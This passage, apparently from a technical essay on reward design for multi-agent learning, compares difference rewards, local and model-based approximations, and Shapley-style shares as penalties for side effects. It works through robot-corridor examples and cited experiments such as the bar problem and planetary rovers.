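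One approximation is that the other agents behave the same way whichever signal agent i receives, and another is that changing the signal only shifts or stretches the spread of values the agent sees for each action. Wolpert warns that if the second condition fails badly, agents with the aristocrat utility may do worse than agents with the team signal. He also notes that applying a nonlinear transformation to the world utility before subtracting might make the signal even more learnable. In a side-effect penalty, this would generally destroy the exact match.

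The weights f also matter. The next table gives the noise variance for a robot in the saturating corridor, averaged over its two actions in proportion to how often it takes each. V is the variance of the robot's own effect.

| How often the robot goes through | Default: detour | Default: corridor | Average, equal weights | Average, robot's own frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 V | 0.50 V | 0.25 V | 0.25 V |
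| 90% | 0.90 V | 0.10 V | 0.25 V | 0.09 V |

If a robot nearly always takes the corridor, the corridor is a much better default than the detour. For this robot, the detour produces the noisiest of the four penalties, though the designer may find it a more natural default because it means staying out of people's way. A fixed default that matches the agent's usual action does almost as well as the best possible average and much better than an average with equal weights.

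The last column shows a self-consistency problem. The weights that minimise the noise are the frequencies with which the agent itself takes each action. But those frequencies are a result of learning, which depends on the penalty, which depends on the weights. A designer can guess the weights in advance, but the guess will be wrong once the agent has learned something. Updating them as the agent learns causes a different difficulty. If the agent takes each action b with probability f(b), its average penalty is

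Σ_a f(a) H(a, w) − Σ_b f(b) H(b, w) = 0

for every w and every choice of f. The agent's average penalty is therefore always zero, however much harm it does. The penalty is useful only if the learning algorithm treats the subtracted average as a fixed number while it compares the agent's actions, and updates that number afterwards.

The aristocrat utility also requires more computation. A fixed default needs one counterfactual per agent at each step, while the average needs one for every action the agent could have taken. Wolpert adds that the designer may not be able to list all these actions, for example if parts of the system are hidden. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari give all actions equal weight and score the system only once, with the agent taking the average action, instead of scoring it for each action and averaging the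 scores. In the corridor, this means calculating the harm with half a robot, which gives 18.72 instead of 18.69 when five others are there. Half a robot is an impossible default, but it doesn't depend on what the robot does, so the penalty is still exactly matched.

### Scaling the signal

Wolpert warns that performance can become substantially worse if the designer subtracts the counterfactual without rescaling the signal. Many of the agents in these experiments use a Boltzmann rule, which makes actions with better estimated values more likely. A temperature parameter controls how strongly the estimates affect the choice, and multiplying the signal by a constant has the same effect as changing it.

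Rescaling only the side-effect penalty would destroy the exact match, but multiplying the whole signal (task reward minus penalty) by a constant or adjusting the temperature would not.

A designer who needs only the right ranking, as in a strict priority order, can remove more of the noise. Wolpert's collapsed utility applies when the agent's actions can lead to only two values of the world utility, given what the others do. It replaces the two values with 0 and 1, or both with 0 if they are equal. In the saturating corridor, the agent gets 1 for going through and 0 for the detour, whatever the others do, so the penalty is flat and has no noise. This signal is factored but no longer exactly matched.

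### The bar problem

From 1999 on, Wolpert, Tumer and their colleagues tested difference signals on tasks in which agents had to raise a score or reduce an error. None of the agents had a separate task reward to weigh against a harm, so the results show how well agents learn from such signals but not how well the signals limit side effects.

The economist Brian Arthur's bar problem is about people who enjoy a bar only if it isn't too crowded. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights every week. A night with x visitors scores x·e^(−x/6), which is highest with six visitors, so there are four times as many agents as would give every night its highest score. Each agent keeps an estimate of its reward for every night and chooses with a Boltzmann rule whose temperature falls over time.

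The experiment compared three rewards. Under the team reward, every agent received the whole week's score. Under the difference reward, each agent received that score minus what it would have been if the agent had not attended any night, although no agent could stay at home. Under uniform division, the agents attending on the same night split that night's score equally.

Agents with the team reward and agents with the difference reward both eventually reached the best possible score, as expected if the two signals share the same equilibria. When only one night counted towards the score, agents with the team reward took 1,250 weeks to get there, about five times as long as agents with the difference reward. When all seven nights counted equally, they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. By the paper's estimate, the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable as the team reward.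 Under uniform division, the score was poor and fell as the agents learned. All these results are averages over 50 runs.

The highest-scoring arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. In a typical run with equally weighted nights, agents with the difference reward had found this arrangement by week 2,000. Their average score was 13.05, compared with 6.01 for the team reward and 3.25 for uniform division. The difference reward steers agents toward whatever raises the score, so a designer who objects to the crowded night would have to change the score. A side-effect penalty would likewise reproduce any mistake in H.

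The paper also varied the number of agents in the version where one night counted, but it reports the results only in a graph. The team reward worked well with few agents and less well as their number grew, while the difference reward's performance changed little.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added a version in which some agents always had to attend the same night as a leader. When the rewards were chosen to exploit this, the difference reward performed badly, because its counterfactual removed the leader but left the followers on the night the leader had chosen.

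### Bins, music formats and faulty devices

The bin-packing test by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari is closer to a penalty, because the agents had to minimize a number. Each of 20 agents chose a bin for one item, and the aim was to use as few bins as possible without overfilling any. After 200 steps, agents used an average of 3.52 bins with the difference signal and 7.84 with the team signal. Simulated annealing, a standard search method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about accepting bad ones, used 6.00. The result was within one bin of the best value in 64% of runs with the difference signal and in none with the team signal. All the methods learned from a smoothed version of the bin count, which encouraged them to leave each bin full or empty.

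The same paper shows how much the choice of default can matter. In a second task, 100 agents each chose three of four music formats, and the score depended on their own preferences, their neighbours' choices and the price of each format. One version used a default of choosing no format, which made the signal similar to the Groves mechanism, and the other used a default of choosing all four. Wolpert and colleagues report that the all-formats version did better by more than two orders of magnitude, though they give the scores only in a graph.

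The two signals are exactly matched, so the default must have affected learning. An agent that always chooses three formats out of four is much closer to choosing all of them than to choosing none, so the result fits the rule that a good default resembles what the agent usually does. "Do nothing" may therefore not be the best default for a side-effect penalty.

Tumer and Wolpert also compared the aristocrat and wonderful life utilities in the experiment where each agent decides whether one faulty measuring device joins a set. A device that reads too high improves the set when the others read too low on average, and makes it worse when they read too high. Which of an agent's two options is better therefore depends on what the other agents choose, as it does with the valves, so no signal based only on the agent's own action can be factored.

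With 100 devices, agents with the aristocrat utility beat greedy search, but agents with the team signal did not. When Tumer and Wolpert increased the number of devices to 1,000, the aristocrat utility beat greedy search by a factor of twenty. They report the wonderful life utility only as a curve, and its results improved with the number of devices only about as fast as those of random choice.

The advantage in noise variance doesn't seem large enough to explain this. For an agent that takes each of two actions half the time, the aristocrat utility halves the variance at best. Another likely reason is that the aristocrat utility gives the agent information at every step. With two actions and equal weights, the sign of the penalty shows whether the other action would have been better, whichever one the agent took. If the default is to leave the device out, the wonderful life utility is always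 0 when the agent leaves it out, so the agent learns nothing about what joining would have done. That matters when the other agents are changing their behaviour, because old information quickly goes out of date. In the corridor, a robot that takes the detour similarly gets a penalty of 0 and learns nothing about how busy the corridor was.

Greedy search is also fairly easy to beat here. Tumer and Wolpert say that 200 steps are too few for simulated annealing to do better. The factor of twenty therefore applies to a short search with many devices, and may not hold for longer searches.

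Lawson and Wolpert tested the form closest to a difference penalty, in which agents try to reduce an error and each agent's signal is that error minus a counterfactual error. The task was to make randomly wired circuits add or multiply two 2-bit numbers. Each circuit had 200 control settings, with one agent per setting, and the error was the share of wrong output bits. On average over 1,000 circuits, agents with the team signal did only slightly better than simulated annealing, while agents with the difference signal did considerably better. These comparisons, too, appear as curves.

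The agents in these experiments need different amounts of information to calculate their counterfactuals. In the bar problem, the other six nights cancel in the subtraction, so an agent needs only the attendance on the night it chose, while calculating the team reward requires the attendance on all seven. Similarly, a robot in the corridor needs only the number of robots there and the formula for the harm. But if a circuit's internal wiring is unknown, the only direct way to learn what the error would have been with one voltage at zero is to set that voltage to zero and run the circuit again.

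## What is lost when an agent is judged only on nearby harm?

Both terms of the difference penalty contain w, the joint action of the other agents, so the designer may need to know what every agent did. In a single corridor, the number of robots there is enough, but in a large warehouse with blind corners and patchy radio, a robot may not know even that. The designer could calculate the penalty only from nearby agents, or learn a model of the harm and use it to estimate the missing values. How much either method loses depends on the shape of the harm and on which term of the formula the estimate replaces.

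### Thirty rovers on a plane

Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, tried the nearby version on simulated planetary rovers. Thirty rovers move over a plane of 100 by 115 units that contains points of interest. An observation is worth more the closer the rover is, and only the closest observation of each point counts. The system-wide reward is

G = Σ_j V_j / min_i δ(L_j, L_i),

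where V_j is the value of point j, L_j and L_i are the locations of point j and rover i, and δ is the squared distance between them, with a floor of 25 for anything within 5 units.

An episode lasts 15 steps. The rovers start near the centre and move up to 10 units in each direction per step, and the simulation adds 10 percent noise to every movement. Each rover has eight sensors, two for each quadrant around it. One responds to the value and closeness of the points in that quadrant, and the other to the number and closeness of the rovers. A small neural network turns the eight readings into a movement, and simulated annealing adjusts the network's weights to raise the rover's reward.

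Agogino and Tumer compared four rewards. The team reward T_i is simply G. The perfectly learnable reward P_i is what G would be if rover i were alone:

P_i = Σ_j V_j / δ(L_j, L_i).

The difference reward D_i is G minus what G would be without rover i:

D_i = Σ_j V_j / min_{i′} δ(L_j, L_{i′}) − Σ_j V_j / min_{i′≠i} δ(L_j, L_{i′}).

A point contributes to D_i only if rover i is the closest rover to it, and its contribution is the improvement over the next-best observation. The paper then shortens this formula to the full value of every observation in which rover i is closest, which is a different quantity. Under the shortened version, a rover slightly closer to a high-value point than its neighbour is credited with the point's full value, although the team would lose almost nothing without that rover. The rover may therefore stay there when observing a lower-value point that no other rover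 is observing would add more to G, so the shortened version isn't factored.

The fourth reward applies the formula for D_i only to rover i and the rovers within a radius ρ of it. It equals D_i when the radius covers the whole plane and P_i when the radius is zero, since no other rover then counts. Agogino and Tumer set ρ to 10, the distance a rover can move in one step, so the circle covers less than 3% of the plane.

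### Mapping the two properties

Before training any rovers, Agogino and Tumer estimated where each reward was factored and where it was learnable. They recorded the states rovers reached by acting at random, and at each state sampled alternative states for the rover itself and for the others. They mapped each state with the sum of the rover's four point-of-interest readings on the horizontal axis and the sum of its four rover readings on the vertical axis, so a rover near many points and few other rovers sits in the lower right corner. They then divided the map into squares and averaged each property within each square. A plus sign for factoredness means the reward agrees with G more often than a random reward would, and a minus sign means less often. A plus sign for learnability means the rover's own moves change its reward more than the other rovers' moves do.

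Rovers that have learned something may visit different states from rovers that act at random. Agogino and Tumer acknowledge this but say a preliminary check found little difference.

Agogino and Tumer trained the rovers in two environments. In the fixed one, 15 points of value 3 lie on the left and a single point of value 10 lies on the right. In the changing one, each episode scatters 100 equal points at random around the starting position, so a rover has to learn a general way of responding to its sensors. The table gives the findings, which they report as maps and learning curves rather than numbers.

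| Reward | Factoredness | Learnability | Result, fixed points | Result, changing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team, T | Full | Low except near points | Slow, but ended above P | Poor |
| Perfectly learnable, P | Low, often worse than chance | Highest | Fast, then stuck at a mediocre level | Got worse with training |
| Difference, D | Full | High | Very good | Best |
| Difference within radius 10 | Slightly below D | Above D near points | Best | Good, but below D |

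A map of the plane shows what held back the rovers with reward P. P usually moves against G in a band between the cluster on the left and the rich point on the right. A rover that would help the team by crossing this band loses reward on the way, so where it ends up depends heavily on its first random moves. The difference reward within radius 10 agrees with G along two passages across the band.

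Agogino and Tumer claim that drawing these maps takes much less computation than training the rovers. Their abstract gives a hundredfold reduction in the changing environment, and their conclusion gives a reduction of ten to a hundred times. Their *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2008) repeats the hundredfold figure, measured against a full simulation. The 2005 paper lists no running times behind either figure. The reduction also applies only to choosing a reward, since the rovers still have to learn from it. The maps don't show how much extra learnability makes up for a given loss of factoredness. The trade-off favoured the local reward when the points were fixed and D when they changed.

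Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer (2014), in *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration*, varied the radius from 1 to 100, and in their version a rover also can't see points of interest beyond the radius. Performance with the difference reward held up as the radius shrank, and performance with P didn't change, since P ignores other rovers. With the team reward, performance fell a lot at moderate radii and recovered slightly at very small ones. Their explanation for the recovery is that rovers that can't sense any others behave much like rovers with reward P. This paper also reports these results only as curves.

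Geometry may explain part of why a radius of 10 worked so well. A rover gets full value for observing a point from anywhere within 5 units of it. Two rovers that both do this for the same point are at most 10 units apart, so each can see the other and neither gets credit for the duplicate. The local reward can miss a duplicate only if at least one of the rovers is more than 5 units from the point, and an observation from 10 units is worth a quarter of the full value.

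This suggests that the radius for a side-effect penalty should take in every agent that affects the same places as agent i. If the total harm is a sum over places, and the harm at each place depends only on the agents near it, then the places agent i can't affect cancel in the subtraction, as the other nights did in the bar problem. The penalty is then exact, however large the rest of the system is. In a warehouse with twenty corridors, a robot needs to know only how many other robots are in its own corridor.

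When the agents are interchangeable, the designer doesn't need to know which of them did what. Singh, Kumar and Lau (2021), in *Approximate Difference Rewards for Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use this symmetry to compute difference rewards from aggregate information. They report better solutions than earlier methods on air traffic control and a cooperative navigation task.

### Two robots and a bend

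A local penalty can be wrong when its radius is shorter than the reach of the harm. Suppose two robots enter the same corridor from opposite ends, and a bend hides each from the other. The designer calculates each robot's penalty from the robots that robot can see. Let h(k) be the harm caused when k robots go through the corridor. If a robot sees m of them, including itself, its local penalty is h(m) − h(m − 1), while the true difference penalty is h(k) − h(k − 1).

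The threshold of three robots needs more traffic. The third row of the table adds a robot at the bend, where both of the first two can see it. The last row adds a fourth robot in the corridor, out of sight of a robot that sees the other two.

| Harm | Robots in the corridor | Robots seen, including itself | True difference penalty | Local penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
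| Saturating | 2 | 1 | 4.05 | 6.93 |
| Threshold | 3 | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| Threshold | 4 | 3 | 0 | 30 |

With additive harm, the bend makes no difference. With saturating harm, each robot is penalized as if it were the first in the corridor. The local penalty is still factored, but it is too high by 2.88. If one robot has to go through and the other would lose 5 in task reward by taking a detour, the other takes the detour and loses 5 to prevent 4.05 of harm. As with a fixed charge, the excess penalty can also help by accident. If each robot would lose 5 by taking a detour, both take one and lose 10 in total, which is less than the 11.0 of harm they would do by staying.

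Yliniemi and colleagues describe two rovers that observe the same point from opposite sides. Each is unaware of the other, and both take credit for the observation. A second observer adds little or nothing, so the rovers are in much the same position as robots under saturating harm.

With threshold harm, the local penalty loses factoredness as well as accuracy. In the third row, the corridor is blocked and either of the hidden robots could unblock it by leaving, but neither is penalized. In the last row, the robot's penalty is 30, although if it left, three robots would remain and the corridor would still be blocked. Failing to count some of the other robots makes the penalty too high if each additional robot adds less harm than the one before, and too low if each adds more, and a threshold can cause either error.

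These errors can be common. Suppose ten robots choose at random and robot i can see only four of the other nine. Its local penalty for going through is 30 whenever exactly two of those four go through, which happens in 192 of the 512 combinations. Its choice changes the total harm in 36 combinations, and the local penalty applies in only 6 of them. On average, the penalty for going through is 11.3, while going through adds 2.1 to the harm. The degree of factoredness is 58%, but this measure can be high for bad penalties when harm has a threshold. A penalty that is always zero scores 93%, because the robot's choice usually changes nothing. When harm has a threshold, a designer should also count how many of the combinations in which the robot's choice changes the harm are penalized.

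Rustagi and Saisubramanian face a related loss of detail when they project a robot's blame for a joint state onto that robot's local state.

### Letting a model supply the missing term

If nobody can calculate H for a joint action that didn't happen, a designer can train a model to predict it. Proper and Tumer did this for air traffic in *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning* (2012). Their agents are fixed points in the airspace around busy airports, and each agent sets how far apart the aircraft passing through it must fly. Nobody has a formula for the result of changing that spacing. The system-wide reward is minus the sum of total delay and five times a congestion term, which grows with the square of the number of landings above an airport's capacity.

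Proper and Tumer trained neural networks on 10,000 randomly generated examples to predict the delay and congestion at each airport from the actions of the agents around it. They summed these predictions to get a model v, and estimated an agent's difference reward as v with its real action minus v with its spacing set to zero. In simulation, agents trained with this estimate clearly outperformed those trained with the global reward or a purely local one. The advantage was larger in a generic airspace with 400 airports, 395 agents and 14,295 flights. *Multiagent Learning with a Noisy Global Reward Signal*, a longer paper by Proper and Tumer, reports 25% lower costs for air traffic than with the global reward, and nearly 200% more reward in a version of the bar problem.

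To see what a model's errors do to a penalty, write the model as Ĥ = H + e, where e(a, w) is its error. If both terms of the difference penalty come from the model, as in Proper and Tumer's design, then switching from b to a changes the penalty by

[ H(a, w) − H(b, w) ] + [ e(a, w) − e(b, w) ].

An error that is the same for both actions cancels, including any error in the parts of the model that the agent can't affect, such as distant airports. The difference between the two actions' errors remains, and it limits the designer's loss per decision in the same way as any other mismatch. If this difference is larger than the change in harm and has the opposite sign, the penalty moves in the opposite direction to the harm and factoredness fails.

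A small model error can reverse the sign of a small effect. In the saturating corridor with 50 of 100 robots inside, the harm is about 39 and one more robot adds about 0.2. If the model's errors for the robot's two actions differ by 0.5% of the total, the penalty can favor the more harmful action. A model therefore has to become more accurate, relative to the total, as the number of agents grows.

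In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) instead observe the actual reward and use the model only for the term they subtract. For harm, this gives the penalty H(a, w) − Ĥ(d, w), or the same expression with the aristocrat utility's average in place of the default. The subtracted term still doesn't depend on the agent's action, so the penalty stays exactly matched even if the model is badly wrong. They prove the corresponding result for policy gradients, a family of learning methods that make an action more likely when a good signal follows it. The argument is sound for a single step, but over several steps the agent's action affects later states and therefore the later subtracted terms, which the proof doesn't account for.

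This arrangement introduces noise. In the threshold corridor, ten robots choose at random, and a model places the threshold at four robots instead of three. The model predicts the harm correctly for 88% of all joint actions. The table compares what robot i learns from four penalties. The detour is the default, and trials are calculated as before.

| Penalty | Changes it gets right | Average penalty for going through, compared with the detour | Trials of each action |
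|---|---|---|---|
| Team penalty | All | 2.1 | 82 |
| Exact difference penalty | All | 2.1 | 53 |
| Observed harm minus modelled counterfactual | All | 2.1 | 256 |
| Both terms from the model | 77% | 4.9 | 20 |

When both terms come from the model, the robot learns quickly but learns the wrong thing. The penalty misses all 36 combinations in which the robot's choice matters, because the model predicts no harm either way. When the first term is the observed harm, the robot eventually learns the right average, but it needs three times as many trials as with the team penalty. Subtracting a poor model's prediction can therefore make learning slower than not subtracting at all, even though the penalty is still factored.

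Castellini and colleagues tested their method on two small grid worlds with teams of up to eight agents, repeating each experiment ten times. In one, agents spread out to cover landmarks, and in the other, predators keep a randomly moving prey in sight. On the landmark task, teams of three did as well with a learned model as with exact difference rewards. Larger teams using the learned model did worse than those using exact rewards, but better than those using any other method in the comparison. On the predator task, the learned model matched or nearly matched the exact version at every team size.

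The model's accuracy accounts for much of this. Castellini and colleagues compared its predictions with the true rewards for states and actions sampled uniformly from all possible ones. The errors grew with the number of agents on the landmark task but stayed low on the predator task. They attribute the difficulty to the training data, which come from the actions agents actually take, while the subtraction requires rewards for actions the agents seldom or never take. As the agents' behavior settles, examples of those actions become rarer.

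In experiments that added artificial noise to the values used in the subtracted term, normal and uniform noise distorted the difference rewards only slightly, probably because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Replacing some values with zero distorted them more, especially on the landmark task, where rewards are frequent. A model of side effects is likely to make this mistake, because a model trained on few examples of damage will tend to predict none. If it always predicts zero in the subtracted term, nothing is subtracted and the penalty equals the team penalty.

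### Models that see only one agent

Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, use even less information. Each agent knows its own state and action and receives the value of G by broadcast. It learns a private model Ĝ_i that predicts G from its own state and action alone. The agent's signal is G minus the model's prediction for a fixed default state and action.

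In a bar problem with 1,000 agents and ten nights, the approximate difference reward led to almost the same final performance as the exact one, although agents took longer to learn. They performed almost ten times better than agents trained on the global reward G. In a task with 10 rovers, agents with the approximation reached 88% of the performance of agents with the exact difference reward and did 23% better than agents with G. With 100 rovers, they reached 79% of the performance of agents with the exact reward and did 49% better than agents with G.

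It isn't obvious why the approximation helps so much. The subtracted prediction doesn't depend on what the other agents are doing at that moment, so it can't cancel the noise from their current choices. At any one step, subtracting it shifts G by a nearly constant amount, and a constant shift doesn't change learnability. The subtraction can remove slow drift in the general level of G while the other agents learn, which may explain the gain. When Castellini and colleagues adapted the method to policy gradients, it did worse than their own central model on both of their tasks.

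Colby and colleagues also sampled a million random situations and found that Ĝ_i was factored in 94% of them with 10 rovers and in 78% with 100. Performance fell along with this share, but they say they can't draw conclusions without further research. Two system sizes are little evidence, and the percentages describe the private model rather than the signal the agents learned from. That signal can also be mismatched for another reason. In the rover test, evolution chose between neural networks that each had their own private model. The subtracted number therefore differed between networks, so a network could score better just because its model predicted a lower value for the default.

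### Training for learnability directly

Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace the difficulty of designing private utility functions to two concepts, factoredness and learnability. They argue that popular methods achieve high factoredness but don't address learnability, which limits them in complex tasks with many agents.

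The method works with value, the reward expected from now on. A network turns each agent's observations into a list of features, and the value is a weighted sum of the features' expected future totals. A vector β gives each feature a number between 0 and 1 for how much it belongs to the agent's own contribution. The agent's private utility is the team's value minus the part that β assigns to the other agents, and training adjusts β to raise an estimate of learnability.

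Kim and colleagues compared their method with six others on five battle maps from the game StarCraft II. On the two maps with the largest teams, only their method learned to win. On a simple task with three predators, their method learned more slowly than some of the others. They attributed this to the extra work of learning the features.

During training on a capture-the-flag game, learnability rose and factoredness fell slightly. The rise is weak evidence because training is meant to increase the same estimate used to measure learnability, and that estimate can be misleading. It divides the change in value from features that β marks as the agent's own by the change from the rest. If β marks every feature as the agent's own, the denominator is zero and the estimate is infinite. But the method then subtracts nothing, so the agent learns from the whole team's value, the signal with the most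 noise from other agents.

The loss of factoredness has a clearer cause. The subtracted part comes from the agent's own observations, which its actions can change, so it doesn't cancel when the agent compares two actions. The objective for β also has no term that protects factoredness. Kim and colleagues attribute the slight loss to the approximation, and suggest training for both properties at once where they conflict.

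## Can the individual penalties add up to the total harm?

So far a penalty has had one job, which is to show a single agent how much its own choice matters. Some designers also want the penalties to be shares of the harm, so that together they make up the whole:

p₁(z) + p₂(z) + … + p_N(z) = H(z) for every joint action z.

People may want the penalties to add up to the total harm for several reasons. If the penalties are fines that compensate people who couldn't use a blocked corridor, they should raise as much as the damage cost. If they explain an accident, shares that add up to 100% are easy to read. Another reason comes from training. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) keeps the score of a whole team of language-model agents, such as a planner, a database agent and an analyst, between 0 and 1. The stated reason is that this limit creates a finite pool of credit and discourages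 runaway incentives.

Difference penalties don't generally add up to the total harm. Suppose four of ten robots go through the corridor and the other six take the detour. The detour is the default, so those six have a penalty of 0.

| Harm | Total harm | Difference penalty of each robot in the corridor | Sum of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 2k | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Saturating, 10 ln(1+k) | 16.09 | 2.23 | 8.93 |
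| 2 for each pair of robots in the corridor | 12 | 6 | 24 |

Each robot's penalty is the harm that the last robot adds. If each extra robot adds less harm than the one before, the penalties add up to less than the total harm. In the saturating corridor, for example, the four penalties add up to just over half of it. If each extra robot adds more harm than the one before, the penalties add up to more than the total.

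The simplest penalty that adds up to the total harm is H/N, an equal share for everyone. It's also factored, since it rises and falls with H, so penalties can always be factored and still add up. However, H/N is as hard to learn from as the team penalty. Its size doesn't matter in a strict priority order, where only the ranking counts, but it is far too weak against a task reward. With ten robots, a robot that would be alone in the saturating corridor adds 6.93 to the harm, while its own penalty rises by only 0.69. Multiplying every penalty by ten makes each robot's penalty change by exactly the harm it adds, but the penalties then add up to ten times the total harm.

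### Exact matching and adding up together

Every exactly matched penalty has the form p_i = H + f_i(w), where w is what the other agents do. If N such penalties add up, then

N·H + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N = H,

and therefore

H = −(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / (N − 1).

Each f_i doesn't depend on agent i's action, so the two demands are compatible only if the total harm H is a sum of terms that each don't depend on at least one agent's action. This condition is also sufficient. If H = g₁ + … + g_N, where g_i doesn't depend on agent i's action, then the penalties p_i = H − (N − 1)g_i are exactly matched and add up to N·H − (N − 1)·H = H.

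For two agents, every term can depend on only one of them, so the harm has to be additive. With three agents, harm that comes from pairs is allowed too. Suppose every pair of robots that meets in the corridor does a harm of 2, and write h₁₂ for the harm that robots 1 and 2 do together. The penalties that work are

p₁ = h₁₂ + h₁₃ − h₂₃, p₂ = h₁₂ + h₂₃ − h₁₃, p₃ = h₁₃ + h₂₃ − h₁₂.

If robots 1 and 2 go through and robot 3 takes the detour, the harm is 2 and the penalties are 2, 2 and −2. Matching requires robots 1 and 2 each to face the full harm of their meeting, because either could have prevented it. Their penalties add up to 4, which is 2 more than the harm, and this surplus has to go to a robot whose action doesn't affect it. Robot 3 therefore gets a rebate of 2 because the other two robots got in each other's way.

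When each agent has two options and the harm depends only on the number k that choose the first, there is a simple test. The two demands are compatible exactly when

h(0) − N·h(1) + [N(N−1)/2]·h(2) − … ± h(N) = 0,

with the same coefficients as in the expansion of (1 − x)^N. A term that leaves out some agent appears twice in this sum with opposite signs, once for each of that agent's options, so it cancels. Only harm that depends on all N agents at once is left over.

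In the saturating corridor the sum is −2.88 for two robots and −0.35 for ten, so the demands conflict in both cases, but only slightly for ten. With ten robots, spreading the leftover over all 1,024 joint actions gives penalties that add up exactly and whose changes differ from the changes in H by less than 0.001. When four robots use the corridor, each of them gets a penalty of 2.82, and each of the six on the detour gets 0.80. Matching fixes the gap between a corridor robot's two options at 2.23, which leaves 7.16 of the harm for the designer to assign through the offsets. As a result, the robots on the detour get 4.80 of the 16.09 in total penalties, even though they kept out of the corridor.

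So the exact conflict can be tiny in a large group, but the resulting numbers are no longer shares in any ordinary sense. A robot's penalty while it takes the detour also varies with the traffic, which brings back some of the noise that the difference penalty removed.

The same condition appears in economics when a group decides how much of a public good to provide and needs its members to report truthfully what the good is worth to them. Groves mechanisms achieve this by paying each member the value that the others get, plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. These payments work like exactly matched penalties, and ideally they sum to zero. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for this in terms of mixed derivatives. It amounts to requiring that the best total value be a sum of terms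 that each leave out one member.

Under mild assumptions, Laffont and Maskin found that balance is impossible for two members. For three or more, it is possible if member i values an amount K of the good at θ_i·K − K²/2. This works because the best total value is then the square of the sum of all the θ's, divided by twice the number of members. Each term in the expanded square involves at most two members' parameters, so with three or more members every term leaves somebody out. Laffont and Maskin conjectured that this quadratic family is the only nontrivial one that permits balance.

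### Partners who share what they produce

The best-known result of this kind, from Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), concerns pay in a team whose members can see the team's total output but not each other's effort. A sharing rule pays member i an amount s_i(x) when output is x, and the amounts must sum to x. Effort is costly, and the efficient effort levels maximize output minus the total cost of effort. Holmström's theorem is that no sharing rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium. The proof below follows Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), which fill in the gaps in Holmström's own proof.

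At the efficient point, a little more effort by member i raises output by exactly as much as it costs member i. If the sharing rules are smooth, member i will supply the efficient effort only if its pay rises by the whole increase in output, so every s_i must have a slope of 1. But the payments sum to x, so the slopes must also sum to 1, and with more than one member both conditions can't hold.

Border points out that the designer doesn't have to accept the smoothness assumption, and gives a proof without it. Suppose one of ten partners slacks off a little, so that output falls by 100 and the slacker saves effort worth about 100. To deter this, the slacker's pay must fall by at least about 100. Nobody can see who slacked, so the pay of all ten must fall by that much, about 1,000 in all. But the partners have to share out all the remaining output, so their total pay can fall by only 100.

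Dropping the requirement that the payments sum to output solves the problem. In Border's example, members each get a fixed bonus that exceeds the cost of their effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. The bonuses total less than the output, and no team member gets the rest. Holmstrom concluded that the job of the principal, who is outside the team, is to administer incentives that don't balance the budget. In his view, this gives firms that partly separate ownership from labor an advantage over partnerships.

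Holmström's theorem doesn't apply directly to side effects. His payments depend only on total output, while a side-effect penalty may depend on what each agent did, which is why harm from pairs can avoid the conflict. But exact matching constrains the penalty at every joint action, while Holmström requires only that one efficient point be an equilibrium. His result also depends on attitudes to risk. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that when team members are risk averse, a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when output is low, can sometimes reach the efficient outcome while balancing the budget. This doesn't help with an agent trained to maximize its expected reward, because such an agent isn't risk averse.

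The reason for the conflict does carry over. Everyone who could have prevented a harm has to face all of it, so when several people could have prevented it, their penalties add up to more than the harm. In a business this matters because the money has to come from somewhere. Training penalties aren't money, so if three robots each lose 30 points for a harm of 30, the designer doesn't need an outsider to absorb the difference. Unless the penalties double as fines, a designer can let them total more than the harm.

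### Shapley shares

The usual way to divide a joint result so that the parts add up is the one Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Every agent starts at its default action, and the agents switch to their real actions one at a time. Agent i's share is the rise in harm when it switches, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could switch. If the defaults do no harm, the increases in any one order sum to the total harm H, so the averages do too.

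Suppose four robots use corridor A, where k robots cause a harm of 10 ln(1+k), and none use corridor B, where k robots cause a harm of 5 ln(1+k). A fifth robot has to choose between the two corridors.

| Fifth robot chooses | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 17.92 | 19.56 |
| Harm the fifth robot adds | 1.82 | 3.47 |
| Its Shapley share | 3.58 | 3.47 |

The robots in A are interchangeable, so each gets a fifth of 17.92. That is the average of what the first through fifth robots add (6.93, 4.05, 2.88, 2.23 and 1.82). The fifth robot adds only 1.82, but its share reflects all five amounts. It therefore goes to B, where it does more harm than it would in A, so the Shapley share isn't factored. Under the difference penalty, the robot goes to A.

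If the other four robots can also move, they follow the first to B, because each has a share of 4.02 in A, while a second robot in B would have a share of 2.75. All five finish in B with a total harm of 8.96. Under the difference penalty, five robots that start in A all stay there, with a harm of 17.92, because none can lower the harm by leaving alone. The shares are the wrong signal, but here they lead the robots out of this poor equilibrium.

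Penalizing each robot for its share of the harm can just as easily lead the robots out of a good arrangement. For example, five side passages could replace corridor B, one for each robot, with harms of 3.5, 4.0, 4.6, 5.4 and 6.9. When all five robots are in A, each has a share of 3.58, so the robot whose passage has a harm of 3.5 leaves. The remaining four now have shares of 4.02, so the robot whose passage has a harm of 4.0 leaves next. Each departure raises the shares of those who stay, until the last robot has a share of 6.93 and leaves for its passage at 6.9. Total harm has risen from 17.92 to 24.4. Under the difference penalty, all five would have stayed, because one robot leaving reduces the harm in A by only 1.82, which is less than the harm in any of the passages.

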